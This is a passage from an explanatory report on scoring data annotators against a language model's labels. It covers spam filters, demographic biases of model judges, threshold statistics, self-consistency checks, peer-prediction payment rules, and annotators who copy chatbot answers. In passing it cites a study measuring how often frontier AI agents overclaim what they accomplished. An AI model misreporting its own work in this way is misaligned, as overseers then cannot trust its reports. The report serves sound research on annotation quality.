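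CrowdTruth is designed to allow for ambiguity. It scores each annotator by multiplying two measures of similarity, one between their labels and those of each other annotator, and one between their labels and everyone else's combined labels. Similarity is the cosine between lists of label counts. If eight of ten other annotators chose "unsafe" and two chose "safe", a person who chooses "unsafe" gets 8/√(8² + 2²) = 0.97 for the match with the combined labels, and one who chooses "safe" gets 0.24. Items with a lot of disagreement count for less, and so do comparisons with low-scoring annotators. Because these weights depend on the scores, the program recalculates both until they stop changing.

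### What the filters removed

The researchers ranked the annotators by each score, removed progressively more of them from the bottom, and checked how accurately this separated spammers from genuine annotators. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody. Each spammer removed adds one correct decision and each genuine annotator removed takes one away, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and average kappa beat removing nobody only while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They did best at 2% to 4%, which is about five people at most in a dataset with 19 spammers. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody.

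The filters also changed the average labels. The researchers measured this error for each item as the difference between the average label of the remaining annotators and that of all the genuine annotators. On the survey, the error hardly changed while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, then grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other filters. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of labels the most, even though it allows for ambiguous items.

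The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators by these methods. This protects the range of opinion reasonably well but does little about spam. Five percent is six people on DICES-350 and ten on the survey, so even a filter that removed only spammers would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers on DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 on the survey.

The filters did badly partly because they are designed to detect the wrong behaviour. Most spammers varied their answers about as much as genuine annotators did and got similar scores. The spammers who stood out were less random than genuine annotators, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Asking them the same question twice wouldn't catch them either, since their answers are consistent.

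Tests with simulated spammers support this explanation. All three filters worked well against spammers who clicked at random, but average kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets against spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE caught all of this second group on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. There, these spammers matched MACE's estimated truth almost perfectly, so they looked more competent than people with real opinions.

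The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the spam labels may contain mistakes because the original researchers inferred who was a spammer from several kinds of information, including attention checks. *Balancing Quality and Variation* recommends using this kind of information, such as time spent and questions with known answers, along with the annotators' labels.

### What carries over to agreement with a model

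The study compared annotators only with each other, so its 5% figure can't be applied directly to a model-agreement score. The problem with fixed answers also applies to such a score, because it follows from arithmetic. If a model marks 70% of comments as safe, a spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with it 70% of the time. A careful annotator who also marks 70% as safe, and has a kappa of 0.2 with the model, agrees with it 66% of the time and gets the lower score. That kappa is realistic for contested items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 among the human annotators of DICES-350 in *AltRA-Test*.

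Cohen's kappa gives a 0 to an annotator who always picks the same label. This helps identify spammers only if careful annotators score clearly above 0, and some of them won't on contested items.

Scoring annotators against a model probably penalizes sincere disagreement too, since any single reference answer lowers the score of everyone who sincerely disagrees with it. Spammers can't shift the model's answers by all clicking the same button, as they can with a majority vote. But a majority vote at least represents the most common view among the annotators. If few of them agree with the model's answer, scoring against it penalizes most of the careful ones.

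A buyer might try to rule this out by checking how well the model's ratings correlate with human ones. But this check is least reliable when the human labels are very uncertain, which is also when it matters most. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that these correlations can look artificially high in such cases.

### Experts, crowd workers and the model

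Human consensus depends on whom the buyer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured this on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. Even the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs.

To avoid breaking ties, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowd workers and the experts still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% they picked opposite winners. In a second dataset, where the benchmark's creators made up one of the groups, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

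Despite these differences, the experts' and crowd workers' labels produced the same ranking when Jha used them to rank six chatbots. A ranking averages over thousands of pairs, so opposite judgments can cancel out, but an agreement score counts every mismatch against the person who made it. The match between the rankings was also somewhat lucky. Jha calculated that with ten chatbots, switching between experts and crowd workers would change at least one position 86% of the time.

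Jha then had three language models judge a sample of the pairs. All three agreed more with the crowd workers:

| Model | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The table covers only pairs on which the model picked the same response regardless of which came first. Across all pairs, the gaps were smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the models they could have been due to chance. Jha compared the models with each group's combined labels, not with individual annotators' labels. Still, if a buyer paid extra for experts and scored everyone against one of these models, the experts would probably score slightly lower.

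Nobody knows why the models lean towards the crowd. Jha first blamed noise in the models' answers but withdrew that explanation, because the models with the steadiest answers leaned less. One untested possibility is that developers trained the models on preferences from crowd workers.

The models' preferences were also unstable, which would affect any score based on them. They reversed on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the responses. When Jha changed only the output format, one model's answers matched its earlier ones on 47.2% of 500 pairs. An annotator could therefore lose points because of how the buyer formatted the model's answers.

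### Which groups models match best and worst

Models also match some social groups better than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on five-point scales. They scored how closely each model's predicted ratings matched the spread of ratings within each group, from 0 (the greatest possible distance) to 1 (a perfect match).

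When the models had no information about the annotator, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. They matched men and women about equally well. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.089 for models without that training. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the predicted ratings by one step. Part of the gap may come from having fewer Black annotators per text, because it shrank when the researchers matched the numbers. Even then, the instruction-trained models were still closer to White annotators than to Black annotators.

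A difference this size would rarely get anyone flagged by itself. But if a buyer removes the lowest scorers, groups that the model matches less well will probably be overrepresented among those removed.

Prompting the model to answer as a member of a particular group doesn't solve the problem. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-trained models to answer as a Black annotator, the models' ratings matched Black annotators' ratings less closely, especially on offensiveness. Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Prompting for a woman's view raised them by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost exactly average.

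*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also reports differences by region. When the researchers built profiles of the models' answers from three other datasets, the models were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When they built the profiles from the annotators' own dataset, the result varied by model.

A model can agree well with the annotator pool as a whole but poorly with one group within it. In Omar and colleagues' test, the model's label replaces one of three human labels on each item, and the model passes if agreement among the three labels falls by no more than a small margin. Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on DICES-350 as a whole. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three models failed among Latinx annotators.

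A human reference can be just as partial. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) had people predict how men and women would judge texts. Their errors rose markedly when predicting the other gender's judgments, especially when women predicted men's. A large open-weight model's errors stayed comparatively steady. If a buyer can't recruit reviewers from the relevant group, a model asked for that group's view may do better than a reviewer from outside it. Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest testing this for each group first.

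### Estimating a separate answer for each group

Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to find spammers without penalizing groups with different views. It works like MACE, except that each item can have a different true label for each group of annotators. Suppose two groups hold opposite views on 30% of items and the larger group determines the majority. MACE can't give a careful member of the smaller group a competence much above 0.7. NUTMEG compares that person's answers with those of the smaller group, so their competence can be close to 1.

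The researchers tested this on synthetic data with 150 annotators, of whom 20% belonged to a minority. NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But NUTMEG needs enough labels from the minority. With five labels per item, it recovered 92% of a minority's views when the minority made up 30% of annotators. When the minority made up only 10%, even 15 labels per item did not match that.

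These tests favor NUTMEG because the simulated annotators belonged to groups with exactly one opinion per item, as the method assumes, and the simulated spammers answered at random, unlike the real ones who stood out in DICES-350. On real data, the researchers checked only whether the labels produced better classifiers, not whether the competence scores were right. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels beat those from MACE and majority vote when the researchers grouped people by age, education or gender, but not by race. For offensiveness, NUTMEG's labels made no significant difference, possibly because attitudes to things like swearing don't follow demographic lines.

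NUTMEG still treats a person who disagrees with their own group like a spammer. The buyer also has to collect personal information about annotators or infer their groups from how they label, and Ivey and colleagues didn't test the second option.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Annotators' reasons for their labels can separate mistakes from differences of opinion without any information about groups. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this on 500 pairs of statements, where annotators decide whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled every pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error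 if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own reason.

In one item, the first statement says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected this reason, presumably after noticing that a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority vote on the reason would have kept the mistake.

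The four annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 items, and 129 of these were errors by this definition. Removing rejected labels raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, but much of the disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 accepted labels per item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has since used the same data to separate the difficulty of items from lasting differences between annotators.

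Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the errors. They gave GPT-4 the labels and the annotators' reasons and had it score how much sense each reason made. Of the 100 labels with the lowest scores, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. At least 43 of the others were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. So even with access to the reasons, GPT-4 was about as likely to give these low scores to legitimate disagreements as to mistakes. Newer models may do better, but a plain agreement score doesn't use the reasons.

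This method is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly five minutes per item. It also relies on people admitting their mistakes. The annotators here were master's students and one of the researchers, who had no reason to defend a bad label, but someone whose pay depends on the result has one. A buyer could more realistically ask for reasons only on the items where an annotator and the model disagree.

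### When the buyer wants one policy

Many buyers don't want a range of opinions. A social media company deciding whether a post stays up needs labels that follow its own policy, which for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Omar and colleagues argue more broadly that most people who train or test a model need one label per item, so they care about what annotators have in common and not about how individuals differ. On this view, an annotator who applies a personal standard instead of the policy has made an error, however sincere and thoughtful that standard is.

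This argument is strong when the policy is written down and covers the case. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed on 93.7% of judgments when they had detailed guidelines, so people can set aside their own views when they know which standard to apply. Anyone can also read a written policy and object to it, whereas the standard behind a model's answers may not be written down anywhere.

The argument supports scoring annotators against the policy, and a model's answers are a good substitute only if the model applies that policy. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which language models often followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. Of three papers that had models grade the fluency of SummEval summaries, only one even gave the model the definition that the human annotators had used.

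Even long guidelines have gaps that annotators have to fill with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in a prescriptive task as a sign that either the annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. A reviewer can usually tell which by looking for a rule that decides the item. If the annotator broke such a rule, the mismatch should count against them. If no rule covers the item, the buyer should add one and not lower the annotator's score.

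## How many checks to make and where to set the threshold

Even when the rules are clear and every item has a right answer, a careful annotator can score low by chance, because a check covers only a sample of their work and some samples contain more mismatches than usual.

### How often a careful annotator fails

The 95% accurate annotator from the earlier example agrees with a 90% accurate model on 86% of items. Suppose the buyer checks 50 items and flags anyone who agrees with the model on fewer than 80% of them. This cut-off is realistic, since *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) gives the same figure as an example for hidden test questions, where annotators who fail more than 20% are removed from the task.

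The careful annotator matches the model on 43 of the 50 items on average and gets a flag at 39 or fewer. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of a flag is about 8%. With 50 gold questions whose answers are all correct, it would be about 3 in 100,000. The 80% cut-off is therefore safe with good gold questions but risky with this model, because the model's mistakes remove most of the gap between the annotator's average score and the cut-off.

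Suppose the pool has 950 such careful annotators and 50 people who click at random on yes-or-no items. A single check flags practically all 50 and about 78 of the careful annotators, so 61% of the flags are false. If only 5 of the 1,000 clicked at random, about 94% of the flags would be false.

Repeating the check flags more careful annotators. Over ten independent checks, each has about a 58% chance of at least one flag, so roughly 550 of the 950 would get one. A buyer who pooled all 500 items and applied the 80% cut-off once would flag about one careful annotator in 10,000. But a pooled score is slow to show a decline in an annotator's work.

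A lower threshold can also help a lot, depending on which annotators the buyer wants to catch. The table keeps the check at 50 items. The last column is for an annotator who works carefully on four fifths of the items and guesses on the rest, so their expected agreement is 79%.

| Threshold | Careful annotators flagged, out of 950 | Random clickers flagged, out of 50 | Chance of flagging someone who guesses on a fifth of items |
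|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78 | 50 | 50% |
| 75% | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| 70% | 1 | 50 | 5% |

The 70% threshold is clearly the best of the three for removing people who click at random. The 80% threshold catches more of the partly attentive annotators, but still only half of them, and it flags many careful people. Checking 200 items at 80% would reduce the false flags to about seven and catch about 62% of the partly attentive annotators.

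A buyer can also choose an acceptable share of flags that are false and let a statistical procedure set the cut-off. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) tested such a procedure on simulated labels from 150 annotators. With a target of 10%, the actual share of false flags averaged between 10% and 13%, and the procedure correctly flagged 48 to 50 annotators on average. A target share of false flags is more useful than a fixed agreement rate, but the procedure still depends on a correct model of how careful annotators behave.

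### How many items to inspect

In practice, samples are often too small for the decisions buyers base on them. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculated the margin of error when an expert inspects part of a batch of 1,000 labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the margin at 95% confidence is plus or minus 5.5 percentage points for a sample of 100 and still 3.75 points for a sample of 200.

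*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites an older rule of thumb that sets the number of control questions at the square root of the number of labels a person provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. The rule is meant for estimating how good workers are and is a poor guide to deciding whom to remove. With 32 model-checked items and an 80% threshold, the careful annotator above would fail 15% of the time.

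Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing for deciding whether to accept a batch without estimating its exact error rate. The buyer chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the tolerable chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a batch. In the most efficient version, the inspector checks one item at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch.

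In a simulation on a dataset where 6.4% of the sentences contained an error, inspecting one sentence at a time took about 98 sentences on average, compared with 278 for a fixed sample. The plan treated an error rate of 2% as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable. The saving shrinks when the true error rate lies between these two limits.

The same approach suits scoring annotators, because the worst ones need very few checks. With a 1% chance of error in each direction, a sequential test can distinguish a random clicker from the careful annotator in fewer than 20 items on average. The buyer can then use the remaining checks on people whose scores are in between.

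These figures assume that mismatches occur independently. Errors within a sentence tend to occur together, so Klie and colleagues count whole sentences rather than individual words or phrases. The same problem arises when an annotator gets many similar items. If the 50 checked items come in ten groups of five, and the annotator and the model agree on all or none of each group, the check has only ten independent observations. The chance of flagging the careful annotator then rises from 8% to about 15%.

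### A model of attention and agreement

The calculations so far take the careful annotator's 86% as given. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues use a model that shows what the expected agreement depends on when people compare two responses. As in the gold-question model, the annotator pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the items and guesses on the rest. When paying attention, the annotator chooses the first response with probability $p$, and an expert who checks the work chooses it with probability $p_e$.

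If their choices on a given item are independent, an attentive annotator and the expert both choose the first response with probability $p\,p_e$ and both choose the second with probability $(1-p)(1-p_e)$. An annotator who guesses agrees with the expert half the time. Together, this gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $p$ and $p_e$ are both 0.9, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert on 82% of items, and an annotator who guesses on a fifth of them agrees on about 76%. If both probabilities are 0.55, the first agrees on 50.5% and the second on 50.4%, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing on every item.

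The formula also shows what happens to a dissenter. Suppose an annotator reads everything carefully, so $\eta$ is 1, but has only a 30% chance of choosing the response that the checker chooses 90% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \times (-0.2) \times 0.4 = 0.34$$

The dissenter scores 34%, compared with 50% for the coin-flipper. If the dissenter paid less attention and guessed on half the items, the score would rise to 42%.

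Few annotators disagree with the checker on most items, and Liu and colleagues consider that case unlikely. But disagreement on a smaller share of items also causes problems. Suppose an annotator holds this unusual view on a fifth of the items and has a $p$ of 0.9 on the rest. Their expected agreement is 72.4%, the same as for an annotator with ordinary views who guesses on 30% of the items. A buyer who looks only at the agreement rate can't tell the two apart, however many checks they make.

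### Why close comparisons require so many checks

The earlier figure of 100 to 500 checks per annotator, for three of four preference datasets, comes from a limit that Liu and colleagues derived for any test of attention. Such a test can fail a fully attentive annotator or pass one who guesses on some of the items. After $n$ inspected items, the chances of these two errors add up to at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

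where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two annotators' labels are expected to look. Take an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items. If attentive people choose the better response 90% of the time, getting the total below 10% takes at least 55 items. If they choose it 55% of the time, it takes about 8,000.

The three datasets mix clear and close pairs, so they fall between these extremes. Even 100 to 500 checks is a best case, because the calculation allows the test to use the true preference probability of every pair. A test that only counts matches with an expert would generally need more checks.

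The estimates also depend on models. For two of the four datasets, Liu and colleagues took the preference probabilities from reward models and adjusted them to fit the recorded labels. They used GPT-4's scores for a third dataset and human scores only for HelpSteer. If some of the recorded labels came from inattentive annotators, the adjustment would make the responses in a pair look more evenly matched than they are, and the estimated number of checks would be too high. The range is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but not a rule for any particular project.

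### Replacing the expert with a model

Using a model as the checker makes hundreds of checks affordable, but it weakens several assumptions behind the formula.

The first is independence, which fails when annotators get their answers from a chatbot that shares the checking model's mistakes. The formula would then count copied answers as evidence of attention. Copying is also harder to notice here than in written work, because a click on one of two buttons has no writing style. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* surveyed researchers, who mostly looked for distinctive writing styles and unusually fast completion.

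More checks also help less when the checker repeats its mistakes. The formula allows the checker's choices to vary, but a model may give nearly the same answer every time. If its $p_e$ on the dissenter's items were 1 instead of 0.9, the dissenter's agreement would fall from 34% to 30%, and checking a thousand more items of the same kind would give about the same low score.

Finally, the buyer has to know how closely a careful annotator's preferences should match the checker's. Otherwise, a low agreement rate is weak evidence of inattention. The match was poor in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where participants compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, only one of which drew on personal information about them. An LLM judge that saw the same information predicted only 59.6% of their strong preferences, and the automatic evaluators chose the personalized answer much more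 often than the participants did. An 80% agreement threshold based on such a judge would flag almost everyone.

A buyer can reduce this problem by having trusted annotators label a sample of the actual work and measuring how often they agree with the model. Their agreement rate is a better starting point for a threshold than a round number like 80%. But it is an average, so a careful annotator with unusual views may fall well below it.

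### Checking annotators against themselves

Liu and colleagues propose avoiding the outside checker altogether. In self-consistency monitoring, the annotator labels some items twice without being told which ones, and the buyer counts how often the two labels match. If the annotator guesses, they match half the time. If the annotator pays attention, they usually match, but Liu and colleagues allow for a probability $\delta$ that the second label is effectively a fresh guess. The expected rate of matching labels is

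$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With a $\delta$ of 0.02, a fully attentive annotator repeats 99% of their labels, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items repeats 89%. About 35 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart, with less than a 10% chance of mistaking either for the other. Dissenters with firm views also repeat 99% of their labels, and the check doesn't penalize them because it doesn't compare their labels with another person's or a model's. The buyer doesn't need an expert but has to pay for the second labels.

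The advantage depends heavily on $\delta$. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 for their main calculations and tried values up to 0.20. Real preferences can be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of them. If all ten were paying full attention, $\delta$ would be 0.64. Distinguishing full attention from guessing on a fifth of the items would then take about 1,100 repeats, more than the 1,000 labels an annotator might produce in a week.

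This estimate is rough because the sample was small, some participants may have been careless, and a change to "about the same" would have counted as a mismatch. Participants also repeated their strong preferences more often (73.9%) than their slight ones (58.6%). In the formula, self-consistency doesn't depend on how close the comparisons are, but these results suggest that close calls lower it too.

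Annotators answer more consistently on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point. Different annotators agreed far less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity in meaning. Self-consistency should work well for this kind of task, because annotators match their own earlier ratings much more closely than they match each other's. A buyer would have to measure $\delta$ with annotators known to be careful before setting a threshold.

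### What self-consistency misses

An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will repeat 100% of their labels when shown the same items again. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a milder form of this behaviour in two of the 21 LLM judges it tested, which had a reliability above 0.95 across repeated runs but favoured one position in about 69% and 63% of their verdicts. Reversing the order of the responses on the second showing exposes an annotator who always clicks left, because they then pick a different response each time. It doesn't expose someone who always picks the longer response or marks every comment as harmless.

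Annotators may also remember their first choice and repeat it without rereading the item. A longer delay between the two showings should help, as should showing many similar items in between. Memory may be a smaller problem than it seems, since annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) didn't notice when researchers had swapped their preferences.

A consistent misunderstanding is harder to deal with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the buyer means something else. That person can be consistent and still answer the wrong question. To detect this, the buyer has to ask annotators how they understand the criterion or examine how their answers vary across kinds of item.

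Automated labelling can also pass a self-consistency check. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 agent runs eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. An annotator who pasted items into a model this steady would look more consistent than the ten people who repeated their own preferences. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), by contrast, the most reliable model tested as a judge on a set of chatbot comparisons gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A self-consistency check might therefore catch some automated labelling on close calls, but it would also flag many honest people.

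Removing inconsistent annotators can also shift the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and filtering out the highly inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers don't know whether the filtering would produce a better reward model. Somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for people who use the top of the scale.

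### Penalties that allow for uncertainty

Liu and colleagues also compared two simple rules for turning a noisy score into pay. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who reaches a threshold, and a linear contract raises pay steadily with the share of checks passed.

Suppose the careful annotator with 86% expected agreement has 50 checked items. A binary contract pays $100 for at least 40 matches, and a linear contract pays $2 per match. Average pay is similar, at about $92 for the binary contract and $86 for the linear one, but the standard deviation is about $27 for the binary contract and $5 for the linear one. Under the binary contract, a single mismatch can cost the annotator the whole $100, although 39 matches are nearly as strong evidence of quality as 40.

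Most people dislike this kind of risk, so a company has to pay more to make the job acceptable. Liu and colleagues measure the loss as how much less the company gains under each contract than it would if it could observe attention directly. If the number of checks quadruples, the loss falls to about a quarter of its original size with a linear contract, but only to slightly less than half with a binary one. They prove that no other kind of contract can make the loss fall at a faster rate than a linear contract does as checks are added, though another contract might do better by a constant factor.

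A suitable linear contract would eliminate the loss with any number of checks if annotators didn't mind risk, but people who depend on the pay generally do.

The analysis assumes that annotators respond to the contract only by choosing how attentive to be, and that more attention produces more matches. It covers only pay, but dismissal has the same problem as a large bonus at a sharp threshold, because one more mismatch can lose someone the job. The annotator with 39 matches out of 50 has an observed match rate of 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 87%, which includes the 86% expected of the careful annotator. A score like that justifies more checks or a slightly smaller bonus, but not removal.

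More checks would narrow the interval, and a linear contract would reduce the pay an annotator loses to bad luck. Neither would help the dissenter who agrees with the checker 34% of the time. At $2 per match, 50 careful labels would earn the dissenter $34 on average, while the coin-flipper would average $50.

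## How annotators respond when agreement with the model affects their pay

Annotators decide how carefully to read each item, and even those who read carefully must then decide whether to submit the answer they believe is correct.

Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 70% chance that response A is better than response B, but an 80% chance that the buyer's model will choose B. If the buyer pays a bonus for each match with the model, the annotator can expect to earn it 20% of the time by honestly answering A and 80% of the time by answering B. Being more confident in A wouldn't change this, because the bonus depends only on whether the answer matches the model's choice.

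This annotator has to know something about the model. The two probabilities together imply that they see at least a 50% chance that the model is wrong on this item. They may have noticed, for example, that the model favours long responses, and B is the longer one.

### What a matching bonus rewards

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) analyses schemes that pay two people according to how closely their answers match. The best-known example is the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture, separately type words for it, and score when they type the same word. A player who recognizes a woodcock may well type "bird", because the other player might not know the species.

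Waggoner and Chen prove that these schemes can reliably obtain common knowledge (what both people know, know that the other knows, and so on) but not what only one person knows.

The result can be much worse than a vague answer. In one of their examples, translated into comment moderation, 40% of comments are harmless, 35% are subtly hateful and 25% are openly hateful. The annotator always recognizes hate but can't tell which hateful comments the model will miss. The model recognizes only open hate and labels everything else harmless. It labels a hateful comment harmless with probability 0.35 / 0.60, or 58%, so "harmless" is the better-paid answer for every comment. An honest annotator would label every comment correctly and match the model on 65% of them, while one who always answers "harmless" would match it on 75% and be wrong on 60%.

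The bonus would do even more damage if it rewarded agreement with a second person, who, unlike a fixed model, could adjust their answers to match the annotator's. If the annotator always answered "harmless", that person could work this out and would then do the same, even on openly hateful comments where both are certain of the truth.

A better payment rule can't fully solve this. Waggoner and Chen show that no rule based only on people's reports can guarantee eliciting more than common knowledge unless it assumes something about who knows what. Their proof uses one person who is far better informed than the others. If the others' answers are the same in two situations, the expert's best-paid report is also the same in both. A retina specialist who can tell dust on the lens from disease would have this problem if the buyer set pay by comparing the specialist's labels with those of a model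 that can't tell them apart.

### Paying for informative answers

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that do make such assumptions, in order to reward honest reporting. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the idea. Its system uses each person's report to forecast another person's, and pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast was.

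Suppose 10% of comments are hateful and annotators are right 80% of the time. Because hateful comments are rare, even when an annotator thinks a comment is hateful, there is a 62% chance that a colleague will label it harmless. A bonus for matching the colleague's label would therefore favour reporting "harmless". Under peer prediction, the system converts a report of "hateful" into a forecast that the colleague will say "hateful" with probability 0.38, and a report of "harmless" into a forecast of 0.22. Given what the annotator saw, the first forecast is correct. If the score is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, the honest report scores 0.763 on average and the dishonest one 0.735.

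The gap is small, but the buyer can widen it by multiplying the payments. It is harder to ensure that the buyer knows these probabilities in advance and that the colleague is honest too.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, need much less advance knowledge because they use each annotator's labels on several items. For each item, the annotator earns

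$$R = A - B$$

where $A$ is 1 if the annotator and a colleague give the same label and 0 if they don't. $B$ is the agreement to expect by chance, which the system estimates from how often each of them uses each label on other items. On average, this is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, $p_o - p_e$. An annotator who always clicks "harmless" earns nothing on average, and neither does one who clicks at random. Two careful annotators who are each right on 90% of items, with both labels equally common, agree on 82% and earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 per item.

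Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, and that no other equilibrium pays better.

The guarantee is weaker when annotators are unsure, as they often are with preference data. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), payment rules that reward honesty when everyone has a plain yes or no in mind generally fail when people hold degrees of belief, because those near the borderline may gain by misreporting.

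### When anyone can query the model

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that an annotator who makes no effort can only guess, and that annotators can't coordinate because they don't know whose labels the system will compare with theirs. Chatbots break the first assumption because annotators can get good answers from them with almost no effort. Chatbots also break the second, because annotators who ask the same one coordinate their answers without communicating.

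The table applies their rule to the balanced yes-or-no task. The careful annotators and the chatbot are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| Annotator | Average reward when compared with a careful colleague | Average reward when compared with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Clicks at random | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the chatbot | 0.32 | 0.50 |

When annotators are scored by agreement with a careful colleague, copying the chatbot already earns them as much as doing the work. When they are scored by agreement with the chatbot, or with a colleague who also copies it, copying earns them considerably more. Dasgupta and Ghosh compensate annotators for effort by scaling up all payments until honest work is worthwhile. Here, that would only increase the advantage of copying.

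Some researchers have proposed using a model as the peer. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a scheme by Liu and Chen that compares each person with a classifier trained on everyone else's answers, and *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) explains how to correct for such a classifier's error rates. Annotators can't normally query a classifier that the buyer trains on the current job, so it is a safer reference than a public chatbot. But correcting for average error rates wouldn't remove the incentive in the opening example, where the annotator knows the model is likely to be wrong on that item.

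The alternative is to pay for agreement with trusted answers. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show that peer prediction can't rule out uninformative answers when people can coordinate on an easily observed feature of an item. They propose having a trusted person check a few items, rewarding agreement with that person on those items and paying unconditionally for the rest. This gives stronger guarantees than many peer-prediction rules while using fewer trusted answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at scale. Chatbots make Gao and colleagues' position more convincing because they let every annotator get the same answers with little effort.

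### How a workforce comes to match the model

An annotator can match the model more often by guessing its answer. This is easiest when the model's mistakes mostly go in one direction. If a model judge keeps marking acceptable medical answers as ambiguous, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the radiology responses, an annotator who notices this can start marking borderline answers the same way.

An annotator who asks a chatbot needs no such insight. They can paste in the item and select the answer it gives. The chatbot doesn't have to run on the buyer's model, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

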